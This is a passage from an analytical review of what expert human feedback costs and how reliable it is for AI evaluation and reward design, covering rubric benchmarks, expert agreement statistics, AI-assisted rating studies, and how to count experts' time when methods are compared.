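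Of the paper's 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed, so nearly half failed to reproduce a single choice by the person who wrote them. Some of the failed rubrics may have been early drafts, and some pairs of notes may have been almost equally good, since one reviewer complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference".

The third set of rubrics comes from NVIDIA's *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025). Its 38 annotators, who had professional knowledge of chemistry, physics, finance or consulting, wrote 80 tasks and their rubrics, and judged three AI-written reports for each task. The times per criterion in the table are calculated from the published totals.

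| | ResearchRubrics | ProfBench | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics | 101 | 80 | 3,108 accepted |
| Total time | Over 2,800 hours | 800 to 1,600 hours | 919 hours |
| Time per rubric | About 28 hours | 10 to 20 hours | 17.7 minutes |
| Criteria per rubric | 26 | 31 | 5 |
| Time per criterion | About 65 minutes | 20 to 39 minutes | About 3.5 minutes |

These times cover different work. The times in the first two columns include inventing the task, but the ProfBench figure leaves out the time of the reviewers, who asked for improvements to 41% of the criteria. The clinicians started from an existing case, usually a short one, and could edit a starter rubric. The final test included only 1,646 of their accepted rubrics, which raises the time to about 34 minutes per rubric used.

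A rubric takes experts' time only once, because an AI judge can then apply it to any number of answers. This saving depends on the judge reaching the same verdicts as experts would. Sharma and colleagues compared AI verdicts with those of nine experts on 303 reports. They used macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly awarded verdicts and gives each type of verdict equal weight. The AI judges scored 0.72 to 0.76 when the only options were that a report satisfied a criterion or did not, and 0.53 to 0.57 when "partially" was also an option.

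Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making scores more informative. But if the verdicts are evenly spread, random guessing would score about 0.5 with two options and 0.33 with three, so the measure itself could account for most of the drop in agreement.

### Which costs developers publish

Developers publish experts' hours more readily than their pay. OpenAI describes its GDPval experts as "well compensated", and NVIDIA says its hourly pay often exceeded that of full-time jobs in the same fields, but neither gives a figure. *ResearchRubrics*, mainly from the data company Scale AI, gives the total hours but no pay. Shah and colleagues value each clinician's rubric at $29.50, based on a rate of $100 an hour, but don't say whether the clinicians were paid that rate. At $100 an hour, each ResearchRubrics question would cost about $2,800.

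*RAVEL* (2026) is more open about pay. Its 36 writing experts received $10 for scoring nine pieces of writing, or about $1.11 per score.

By contrast, papers often report the cost of AI judging to the cent. *DRBench Pro* (2026) puts it at 27 cents per report, and Wang and colleagues say a run of ProfBench costs $12. None of these papers reports what a developer spends on expert feedback to train its commercial models, or how often those experts agree, so the costs of building tests are a poor guide to the cost of training.

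### Agreement depends on the question

Experts agree far more about whether an answer meets a written criterion than about which answer is better. In ProfBench, three annotators in the same field reached a kappa of 0.91 when judging whether answers met the criteria, and ten PhD-level annotators reached 0.84 in DRBench Pro. The kappa for comparing research reports was only 0.43, ranging from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law and regulation.

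Everyone was applying the same criteria, so the high figures don't show that rubrics settle disagreements. Much of the disagreement had moved from scoring answers to deciding what to reward. Two doctors can agree on whether a note mentions a follow-up appointment and still disagree on whether it should. When two clinicians in Shah and colleagues' study wrote rubrics for the same case, the two resulting rankings of ten notes typically had a Kendall's tau of 0.38 to 0.57. Ignoring ties, the rankings matched on the order of about 69% to 79% of the pairs.

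Agreement was lowest in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), in which three psychiatrists with similar training and the same instructions rated 360 AI responses about mental health on eight factors. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when their scores have little in common, was 0.09 to 0.30.

The three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they described different frameworks for judging a response, and the researchers suggest that they also differed in how much risk they would tolerate and how directive they thought a model should be. One psychiatrist might want the model to send a distressed person to emergency services immediately, while another might want it to keep the person talking. A model trained on their average rating could learn a compromise that both consider bad care.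 The sample is too small to show how common each view is, but it does show that experts with similar training can apply different standards.

### Why agreement is not correctness

Suppose that every comparison has a correct answer, and that two experts are each right 83% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 72%

Agreement of about 71% could come from fairly accurate experts who sometimes make mistakes, or from experts who make no mistakes but have different priorities, with some valuing thoroughness and others brevity, for example. In the second case, a majority vote only shows which priority is more common in the group, and a developer then has to decide whose priority the model should follow.

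High agreement can also be misleading, because experts who share a misconception can agree and all be wrong. A model that avoids their mistake would get a lower agreement score than one that copies it. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which compares human and AI scores for student writing, makes the same point about AI raters.

### Helping people judge with AI

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could help people check facts. Raters recruited through Prolific judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. A judgment counted as right if it matched the majority verdict of three specially trained raters. On 1,918 sentences, individual raters without help were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%.

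The AI was much less accurate (60.5%) on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The researchers gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output on these sentences.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

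Search results and quotations raised overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict did not significantly improve overall accuracy, because people followed the AI when it was wrong as well as when it was right.

In a later round, after the pool of raters had gained practice, their accuracy without help on all the sentences rose to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output and its confidence made them less accurate.

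Practice may also explain part of the paper's main result, a two-point gain in accuracy when raters had help. The method used the AI's verdict where the AI was confident and the raters' majority vote elsewhere. It was 91.3% accurate with assisted raters and 89.3% accurate with unassisted ones. But the assisted raters worked later, and some may have taken part before. In the last round, the method reached 90.3% without any help.

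The results also do not show whether the help saved time. Raters took about 2.4 minutes per sentence without help in the first round and about 4.1 minutes with quotations in the later round, but the later round included only sentences that were difficult for the AI.

A follow-up by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, covered questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception. Where GPT-5-mini was least confident, showing people the model's two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one of the 122 test items. People improved by 17.4 points when the AI's suggestions were correct, and by a non-significant 5.3 points when they were wrong. The help therefore did little to make people better at catching the AI's errors, which is the main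 reason for having them check its work.

Drafts can also change people's answers to questions that have no single correct answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled the themes in quotes from community discussions. In the main dataset, people without help took an average of 54 seconds per quote, while people who saw GPT-4's suggested labels took 66 to 79 seconds. The suggestions didn't make the work faster, though the extra time may be because people also had to rate them.

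When people worked without GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of five chose only 40% of the labels it would have suggested. With suggestions, the share rose to between 81% and 87%. One label, for people who based vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 uses to 19. The people who saw suggestions were also more confident in their answers. GPT-4 would appear much more accurate if a developer tested it against labels chosen with its suggestions rather than labels from people working alone.

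These were all crowdworkers or other non-specialists, so experts might be better at resisting bad suggestions. Paying people to be careful may not be enough. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where people corrected tables that an AI had filled in, bonuses for the best performers did not improve accuracy.

### Replacing expert labels and rubrics

An AI can also grade work in place of an expert. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between experts. If guessing would get 50%, the grader's margin over chance is about a quarter smaller than the experts'. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for expert grading.

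The difference in cost between AI and clinicians is largest for rubrics. Shah and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model write a rubric for each of 823 cases for about $14, or 2 cents each. A clinician's rubric cost $29.50. However, nearly half of the clinicians' rubrics failed a test that the AI's rubrics did not have to pass.

The researchers used both kinds of rubric to rank notes from seven versions of the software. The table gives the range of median Kendall's tau between rankings.

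| Rubrics compared | First four versions | Last three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians' | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.43 |
| A clinician's and the AI's | 0.34 to 0.44 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

By the end, the AI's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did. But about two-thirds of this relative improvement came from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other. Shah and colleagues attribute that drop to most of the later notes scoring near the maximum, which made them hard to rank.

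The paper attributes the rest to improvement in the AI's rubrics, which seems mistaken. It counts only one AI rubric per case, all written by the same model, so apparently the same rubrics were used to rank the notes from every version, and only the notes changed. Canvas Medical, which makes the software, funded the study and employs several of its authors.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand the experts' criteria, the macro F1 between AI judges and experts fell by 15 to 22 points. This may overstate the harm, because the experts had presumably judged the reports against the original wording, while the AI judges used the expanded version. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts wrote their own rubrics before seeing the AI's. They then rated every AI rubric acceptable or mainly acceptable, but the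 correlation between AI and human scores was only 0.54, so finding a rubric acceptable is evidently a much weaker test than checking whether it gives the same scores.

Having experts correct an AI's draft is a possible compromise. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a method for generating and refining rubrics automatically, recommends that experts always review the results and claims that this still saves an enormous amount of time. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), software developers revised 50 AI-written rubrics for judging bug fixes. The median revision was equivalent to 14% of the draft, and the developers corrected AI errors in nine rubrics. That count covers only the errors they noticed, and Schroeder and colleagues' results suggest that people reviewing a plausible draft may accept too much of it.

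## Should the time spent eliciting expert preferences count when methods are compared?

Expert feedback on language models can take hours, and some developers report how long it took. But studies of tools for reward designers often leave out the expert's time. In their 2025 study of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, Muslimani and colleagues timed the practitioners but acknowledge that they did not measure the time it took to produce the expert's ranking.

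Leaving out elicitation time doesn't favour either method in that study. Every participant worked both with and without the coefficient and could consult the same ranking each time. A program computed the ranking from the task's score, so no expert spent time on it. The time needed to produce a ranking would affect the comparison only if designers without the coefficient also worked without a ranking.

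Suppose a real expert needs 30 minutes to rank the 12 trajectories. The table adds this assumed time to the study's average times for a session of four choices.

| Time counted | Without the coefficient | With the coefficient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner only | 11.0 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 49% less |
| Both people, if both methods use a ranking | 41.0 minutes | 35.6 minutes | 13% less |
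| Both people, if only the coefficient needs a ranking | 11.0 minutes | 35.6 minutes | 3.2 times as much |

The same measurements can therefore make the coefficient appear to save a lot of time, save a little or add a lot. The bottom row is the least certain because its 11 minutes come from people who had a ranking to consult. Without one, they might have decided faster, with less to look at, but they would probably have chosen worse. The study did not test people without a ranking.

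### Reasons to count expert time

Some researchers have argued that human time belongs in the comparison. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) assume that every question a robot asks uses resources, such as the time a person takes to answer it, so the robot should not ask unlimited questions. In *Towards Anytime Active Learning*, Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic let a program set how long an expert spends labeling each item. Less time on an item may produce a worse label but leaves more time for others, so the program has to balance the quality of each label against the time it takes.

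Counting questions instead of time can put two methods in the wrong order. If one method needs 100 questions that take four seconds each and another needs 40 that take 15 seconds each, the method with fewer questions takes 50% longer. The same problem arises in text labelling. In *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008) compared ways of choosing which text people should label with parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and estimated the hours of work instead of only counting labels. To reach 96.5% accuracy, their approach needed 77% fewer hours than choosing text at random. They argue that researchers should measure cost whenever they assess such methods.

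Another argument for counting experts' time, which none of these papers makes, is that a method can shift work from people researchers time to people they don't. In the bottom row of the table, the practitioner saves about five and a half minutes and the expert spends 30 minutes. A study that timed only practitioners would report that the method halves the work. If researchers count only practitioners' time, they have a reason to favour methods that require more work from experts.

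This argument is strongest when experts are expensive or hard to reach, which is also when a practitioner most needs their help. It matters much less when the practitioner is also the expert, since the practitioner's own time then includes any extra work.

### Reasons to leave it out

The arguments on the other side are not from published papers, although some published findings bear on them.

The expert spends the time once, and the team can use the result many times. After an expert has ranked 12 trajectories, a program can score any number of candidate reward functions against that ranking with almost no extra effort. Counting the full 30 minutes against a single session of four choices therefore overstates the time per choice for a team that will make hundreds of choices.

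But a ranking covers only the behaviour it includes. A new layout, a new task or a client with different priorities may need a new ranking. An agent can also discover behaviour unlike anything the expert has seen, as happened when Ibarz and colleagues trained new Atari agents on reward models they had stopped updating. Reuse is a good reason to divide the expert's time by the number of uses, but not to count it as zero, especially when nobody reports how many uses a ranking gets.

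A better objection is that every method requires knowing what the expert wants. Without a ranking, a practitioner would have to learn this another way, perhaps in a conversation that also takes half an hour. Using the coefficient would then take no extra time from the expert.

This is a convincing reason not to assume that the alternative takes no expert time. However, that time can be left out of the comparison only if it is the same for both methods, and nobody knows whether a conversation takes longer than a ranking or leads to better rewards. The argument therefore supports measuring the expert's time under both methods.

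Times from small studies also transfer poorly to other work. A comparison took seconds for robot clips but over an hour for the professional work in GDPval, so a ranking that takes two minutes in one field could take more than a day in another. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) include human cost in their definition of a good method, but accept that the right way to measure it depends on the field.

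Still, leaving out the expert's time amounts to estimating it at zero. If a paper reports that an expert made 30 comparisons at a minute each, readers can replace the minute with a figure from their own field, but they can't correct for work that the paper doesn't report.

Finally, some of the time may benefit the expert, because people don't always know what they want until somebody asks. One participant in Li and colleagues' study wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". Finding such a contradiction is part of specifying a task, so it seems wrong to call all of the time overhead. But if researchers score a method against the preferences people settle on, its accuracy already reflects this benefit, and deducting the time as well would count the benefit twice.

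### Giving every method the same five minutes

Li and colleagues express the trade-off between cost and accuracy as a quantity to minimise, averaged over users:

α × C(s) + β × A(f, f̂)

Here s is what a person has told the program, and C(s) is the time and mental effort it took to say it. The person's actual judgments are f, the program's predictions of them are f̂, and A is the disagreement between the two. The paper calls A "alignment", but defines it so that lower is better. α and β are the weights on C(s) and A.

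For example, suppose one method takes five minutes of a person's time and leaves a disagreement of 30%, while another takes ten minutes and leaves 25%. The longer method is better only if reducing disagreement by one percentage point is worth more than a minute of the person's time. That depends on the person and the task, so we can't tell which method is better from the measurements alone. A developer might reasonably choose the longer method for a medical system and the shorter one for a music app.

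Li and colleagues didn't have to put a price on people's time because they gave every method the same five-minute limit. They then compared how well a program could predict people's judgments. The preregistered experiments had 388 participants, most or all of them from Prolific, and covered three tasks: predicting which online articles a person would want to read, when the person thinks it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings the person thinks look like valid email addresses.

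Some participants wrote a description of their preferences. Others responded to GPT-4, which gave each group either open questions, yes-or-no questions or invented examples to judge. In the article task, two more groups labelled existing articles, chosen either at random or for variety. Each group in each task had 19 to 31 people. Afterwards, everybody judged a set of test items, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from their earlier responses.

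The researchers also measured how quickly each method worked. After every minute, they calculated how much the information gathered so far had raised the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answers. They then plotted this gain against time and took the area under the curve. Over five minutes, a method that gains 10 percentage points steadily in the first minute and then stops improving has an area of 45, while one that gains the same 10 points steadily over all five minutes has an area of 25. A score taken only at the end would rate them equally, although an expert could stop using the faster method after one minute and lose none of the gain.

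By this measure, yes-or-no questions from GPT-4 did better than written descriptions in all three tasks, although the difference in the bread task was not statistically significant. Across all three types of question, the paper reports that GPT-4's questions beat written descriptions in seven of ten comparisons, but three types of question and three tasks make only nine comparisons, and the paper doesn't explain the tenth. Participants generally found answering GPT-4's questions no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less. In the email task, predictions based on the written descriptions were slightly worse than predictions made with no information, though the researchers say this could be noise.

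This design is much fairer than counting questions, but the five minutes exclude the time people spent waiting for GPT-4 to produce its next question. Excluding that time makes sense for comparing types of question, because a faster model would shorten the wait. But an expert usually can't do much else while waiting, so anyone choosing a method for real use should add the wait back.

People who wrote a description could also finish before the five-minute limit. If some of them took only two minutes, their method took less time than the comparison suggests. Labelling existing articles takes more time than it suggests, because a developer has to collect the articles first, and the user's five minutes don't include that work. Li and colleagues drew their articles from a public dataset of 160,000, and left the labelling methods out of the other two tasks because no similar collections were readily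 available.

The study was simpler than most reward design in that each participant was both the expert on their own preferences and the only person working during the five minutes. When an expert and a practitioner share the work, giving two methods equal time requires deciding how many minutes of one person's time equal a minute of the other's.

### Stopping when a question costs more than it is worth

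A program can also take the person's time into account while it is asking questions. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a household robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate and asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The answer would halve the range of possible speeds, but nobody can see the difference, so the question wastes the person's time.

Such questions come from a popular method called volume removal, which looks for questions where the program considers each answer equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, by this standard, no question is better than showing the person two identical clips. They propose choosing questions by information gain instead:

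information gain = program's uncertainty about the answer − person's expected uncertainty when answering

Both uncertainties are entropies, measured in bits. A choice has an entropy of 1 bit if both outcomes are equally likely and 0 if the outcome is certain. For two identical clips, the program's and the person's entropies are both 1 bit, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. A question is good when the program can't predict the answer but the person can give it easily.

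Suppose the program assigns equal probability to two reward functions. Clip A's return is 2 higher than clip B's under one of them and 2 lower under the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person has an 88% chance of picking the clip they really prefer. Their answer reduces the program's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, so the information gain is 0.47 bits.

The program then subtracts each question's cost from its information gain. Bıyık and colleagues prove that it should stop as soon as every question's cost exceeds its gain. Because answers overlap, a question reveals on average no more after other answers than it would now, so asking a series of questions would not be worthwhile either.

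The next table continues the example, which is not from the paper. It assumes that the person picks the same clip every time and answers each repeat independently.

| Answers so far | Probability of the favoured reward function | Gain from asking again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.47 bits |
| 1 | 88% | 0.21 bits |
| 2 | 98% | 0.04 bits |

If the penalty for the person's time is 0.1 bits per question, the program asks twice and stops at 98%. If the penalty is 0.3 bits, it stops after one answer, at 88%. The penalty therefore determines how accurate the learned reward will be, so somebody has to choose it carefully.

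Nobody knows how many bits a minute of a surgeon's time is worth. Even if we did, a bit of information about one part of the reward function may be worth more than a bit about another. For example, learning exactly how much a person dislikes grass is useless if the robot will never encounter any. This objection isn't in the paper, but it suggests that a program should measure the value of an answer by how much it improves the robot's behaviour.

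*Asking Easy Questions* did not face this problem when it tested its stopping rule, because all the users were simulated. Its main cost function gave a lower cost to questions whose two clips differed mainly in one feature, since these may be easier to interpret, and did not represent minutes. The researchers then adjusted the basic cost of a question by observing when the learned reward stopped improving for 100 simulated users. With 100 new simulated users, the rule stopped close to the best point, and results were similar when every question had the same cost. This shows that the rule works once someone has set a suitable cost, but the researchers could set it this way only because they knew the true rewards.

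The paper compared two ways of choosing questions in studies with real people. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that throws objects into baskets, and 12 did so for a real robot arm. In each task, everyone answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 by volume removal, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions significantly easier to answer in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The paper doesn't report how long people took to answer, so we can't tell how much time the easier questions saved.

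### When one demonstration replaces many questions

People can also demonstrate the behaviour they want. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) combine demonstrations with preference questions in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. They prove that, under their model, a program learns at least as much when it collects demonstrations first as when it asks questions first. Demonstrations give the program a rough idea of the reward, which it can use to choose better questions.

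In simulations, the program learned as much from one demonstration and 10 questions as it did from 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 with a robot arm. (The paper also describes these runs as having only 25 questions, so it is unclear where the 30 and 35 come from.) By these figures, one demonstration replaces 10 to 25 questions. More demonstrations did not always help. With the robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, the program learned more slowly from three than from one.

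One demonstration could replace 10 to 25 questions, but whether it saves time depends on how long each question takes. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed four seconds per question. At that speed, 10 to 25 questions take 40 to 100 seconds, and steering a robot through a task could easily take longer. But in a user study with a real robot arm, Bıyık and colleagues' program needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, so a person would spend 7 to 19 minutes just waiting for the questions.

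The 15 participants in that study used two systems. One learned from five demonstrations, and the other from one demonstration and 15 questions. The researchers chose these numbers so that a simulated user would teach both systems about equally well, but this did not ensure that both would take the same amount of a person's time. The 15 questions alone involved about 11 minutes of waiting.

Participants thought the robot trained with questions did the task better, and most would choose that system again. They did not find it significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), even though many had struggled to steer the robot. The clearest complaint, which several participants made, was about the wait, and a count of demonstrations and questions would not include that time.

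### When does a ranking pay for itself?

The same kind of calculation shows when a ranking for the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient would be worth an expert's time. The numbers here are illustrative and combine Muslimani and colleagues' results with several assumptions.

Twelve trajectories can be ranked in 479,001,600 orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes if there are no ties, so 28 comparisons can distinguish at most 2²⁸, or about 268 million, orders, and 29 can distinguish at most about 537 million. Any method of ranking 12 trajectories by comparing pairs therefore needs at least 29 comparisons in the worst case. At about a minute each, 29 comparisons take about half an hour, as assumed earlier.

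Practitioners took 327 seconds less, on average, for a session of four choices when they saw the coefficient. The number of sessions that repays the expert's time is

sessions = expert's time × relative cost of that time / practitioner's time saved per session.

If the expert and the practitioner earn the same, the break-even point is 1,800 / 327 = 5.5 sessions, so the ranking pays for itself in the sixth. If the expert's time costs twice as much as the practitioner's, it takes 12 sessions, because 11 fall a few seconds short.

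Six sessions amount to 24 choices. The experts who wrote rewards for the food-and-water task tried about four functions in an hour. A designer who compares each new function with the best one so far would make three choices in that time, so 24 choices represent about eight hours of such work. On time alone, a ranking makes sense for a team or a long project, but not for one designer who has only an afternoon.

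The result also depends heavily on how long the expert takes per comparison. At four seconds each, the ranking takes about two minutes and saves at least that much time in the first session. At an hour each, it takes 29 hours, and saving that much time takes about 320 sessions.

The practitioners' time saving is also uncertain, since it was not statistically significant. If the true saving is 100 seconds, the break-even point at equal wages rises from six sessions to 18. If there is no true saving, the ranking never breaks even on time alone.

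But the coefficient's clearest benefit was accuracy. The share of correct choices rose from 65% to 93%, which is about 1.1 more correct choices in a session of four. If a wrong choice costs the practitioner some number of minutes to discover and fix, the benefit of each session in minutes becomes

5.45 + 1.1 × cost of a wrong choice.

The table gives the number of sessions needed to repay a half-hour ranking.

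| Cost of a wrong choice | Sessions, equal wages | Sessions, expert costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 12 |
| 3 minutes | 4 | 7 |
| 11 minutes | 2 | 4 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 1 |

In the study of experts' rewards, a full training run took between 3 and 11 minutes, so a mistake that wastes a single run loses that much time. Once a wrong choice wastes more than about five minutes, the better choices are worth more than the time saved. For a robot or a large model, where training can take days, the ranking would be worthwhile almost immediately even if it saved the practitioner no time.

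This part of the calculation probably makes the coefficient look too good in one respect, because the rise to 93% came from a ranking without mistakes and from pairs of reward functions in which one was usually almost useless. If a real expert's ranking and harder choices halved the gain in accuracy, it would take three sessions instead of two to recover the cost of a ranking, assuming a mistake wastes 11 minutes and wages are equal.

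In another respect, the calculation may be unfair to the coefficient. It counts all the time spent eliciting the ranking against the coefficient, but participants could also see the ranking when they worked without the coefficient and got 65% of their choices right. Practitioners with only a written description might have done worse, and that difference would then be part of the ranking's benefit too.

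### What a fair comparison would report

The time reported in a results table can be a small part of the time the work takes. In the 2025 study, the average times for the three conditions add up to 23 minutes, but a session lasted about 90 minutes. Participants spent the rest learning the task, studying the ranked clips and filling in questionnaires. A practitioner could skip the questionnaires but would still have to learn the task and what the expert wants.

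A fair report would therefore give separate times for each person and separate the work they do once from the work they repeat.

| | Once for each task | Each time the reward changes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | Explaining the task, ranking the first trajectories | Answering new questions, ranking new kinds of behaviour |
| Practitioner | Learning the task, collecting trajectories to rank | Choosing or adjusting the reward, checking the trained agent |

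These times should include any waiting during which the person can't do other work. Reporting pay rates would also help readers decide how to weigh an expert's hour against a practitioner's. With these figures, readers can divide the cost of a ranking by the number of times they expect to use it, whether that is once or 50 times.

Researchers should also compare accuracy at equal total time, as Li and colleagues did for people working alone. To test the coefficient this way, they could give each pair of an expert and a practitioner 60 person-minutes. In one group, each pair would talk for 15 minutes, which uses 30 person-minutes, and the practitioner would then work alone for 30 minutes. In two other groups, the expert would rank trajectories for 30 minutes and the practitioner would spend 30 minutes choosing a reward function, with the coefficient in one group and without it in the other.

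These totals are equal only if both people's time costs the same. If the expert's time costs twice as much as the practitioner's, the conversation costs as much as 75 minutes of the practitioner's time and the ranking as much as 90. Researchers would have to either choose the relative cost before the experiment and adjust the time limits to match, or record accuracy every few minutes so that readers can compare the methods using their own relative cost.

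The study would need real experts with their own preferences, not a ranking computed from a known score. Researchers could measure accuracy by having each expert judge the trained agents at the end, without knowing which method produced each one. The time spent on this final judgment should not count against the 60 minutes, because it is part of the experiment rather than of any method.
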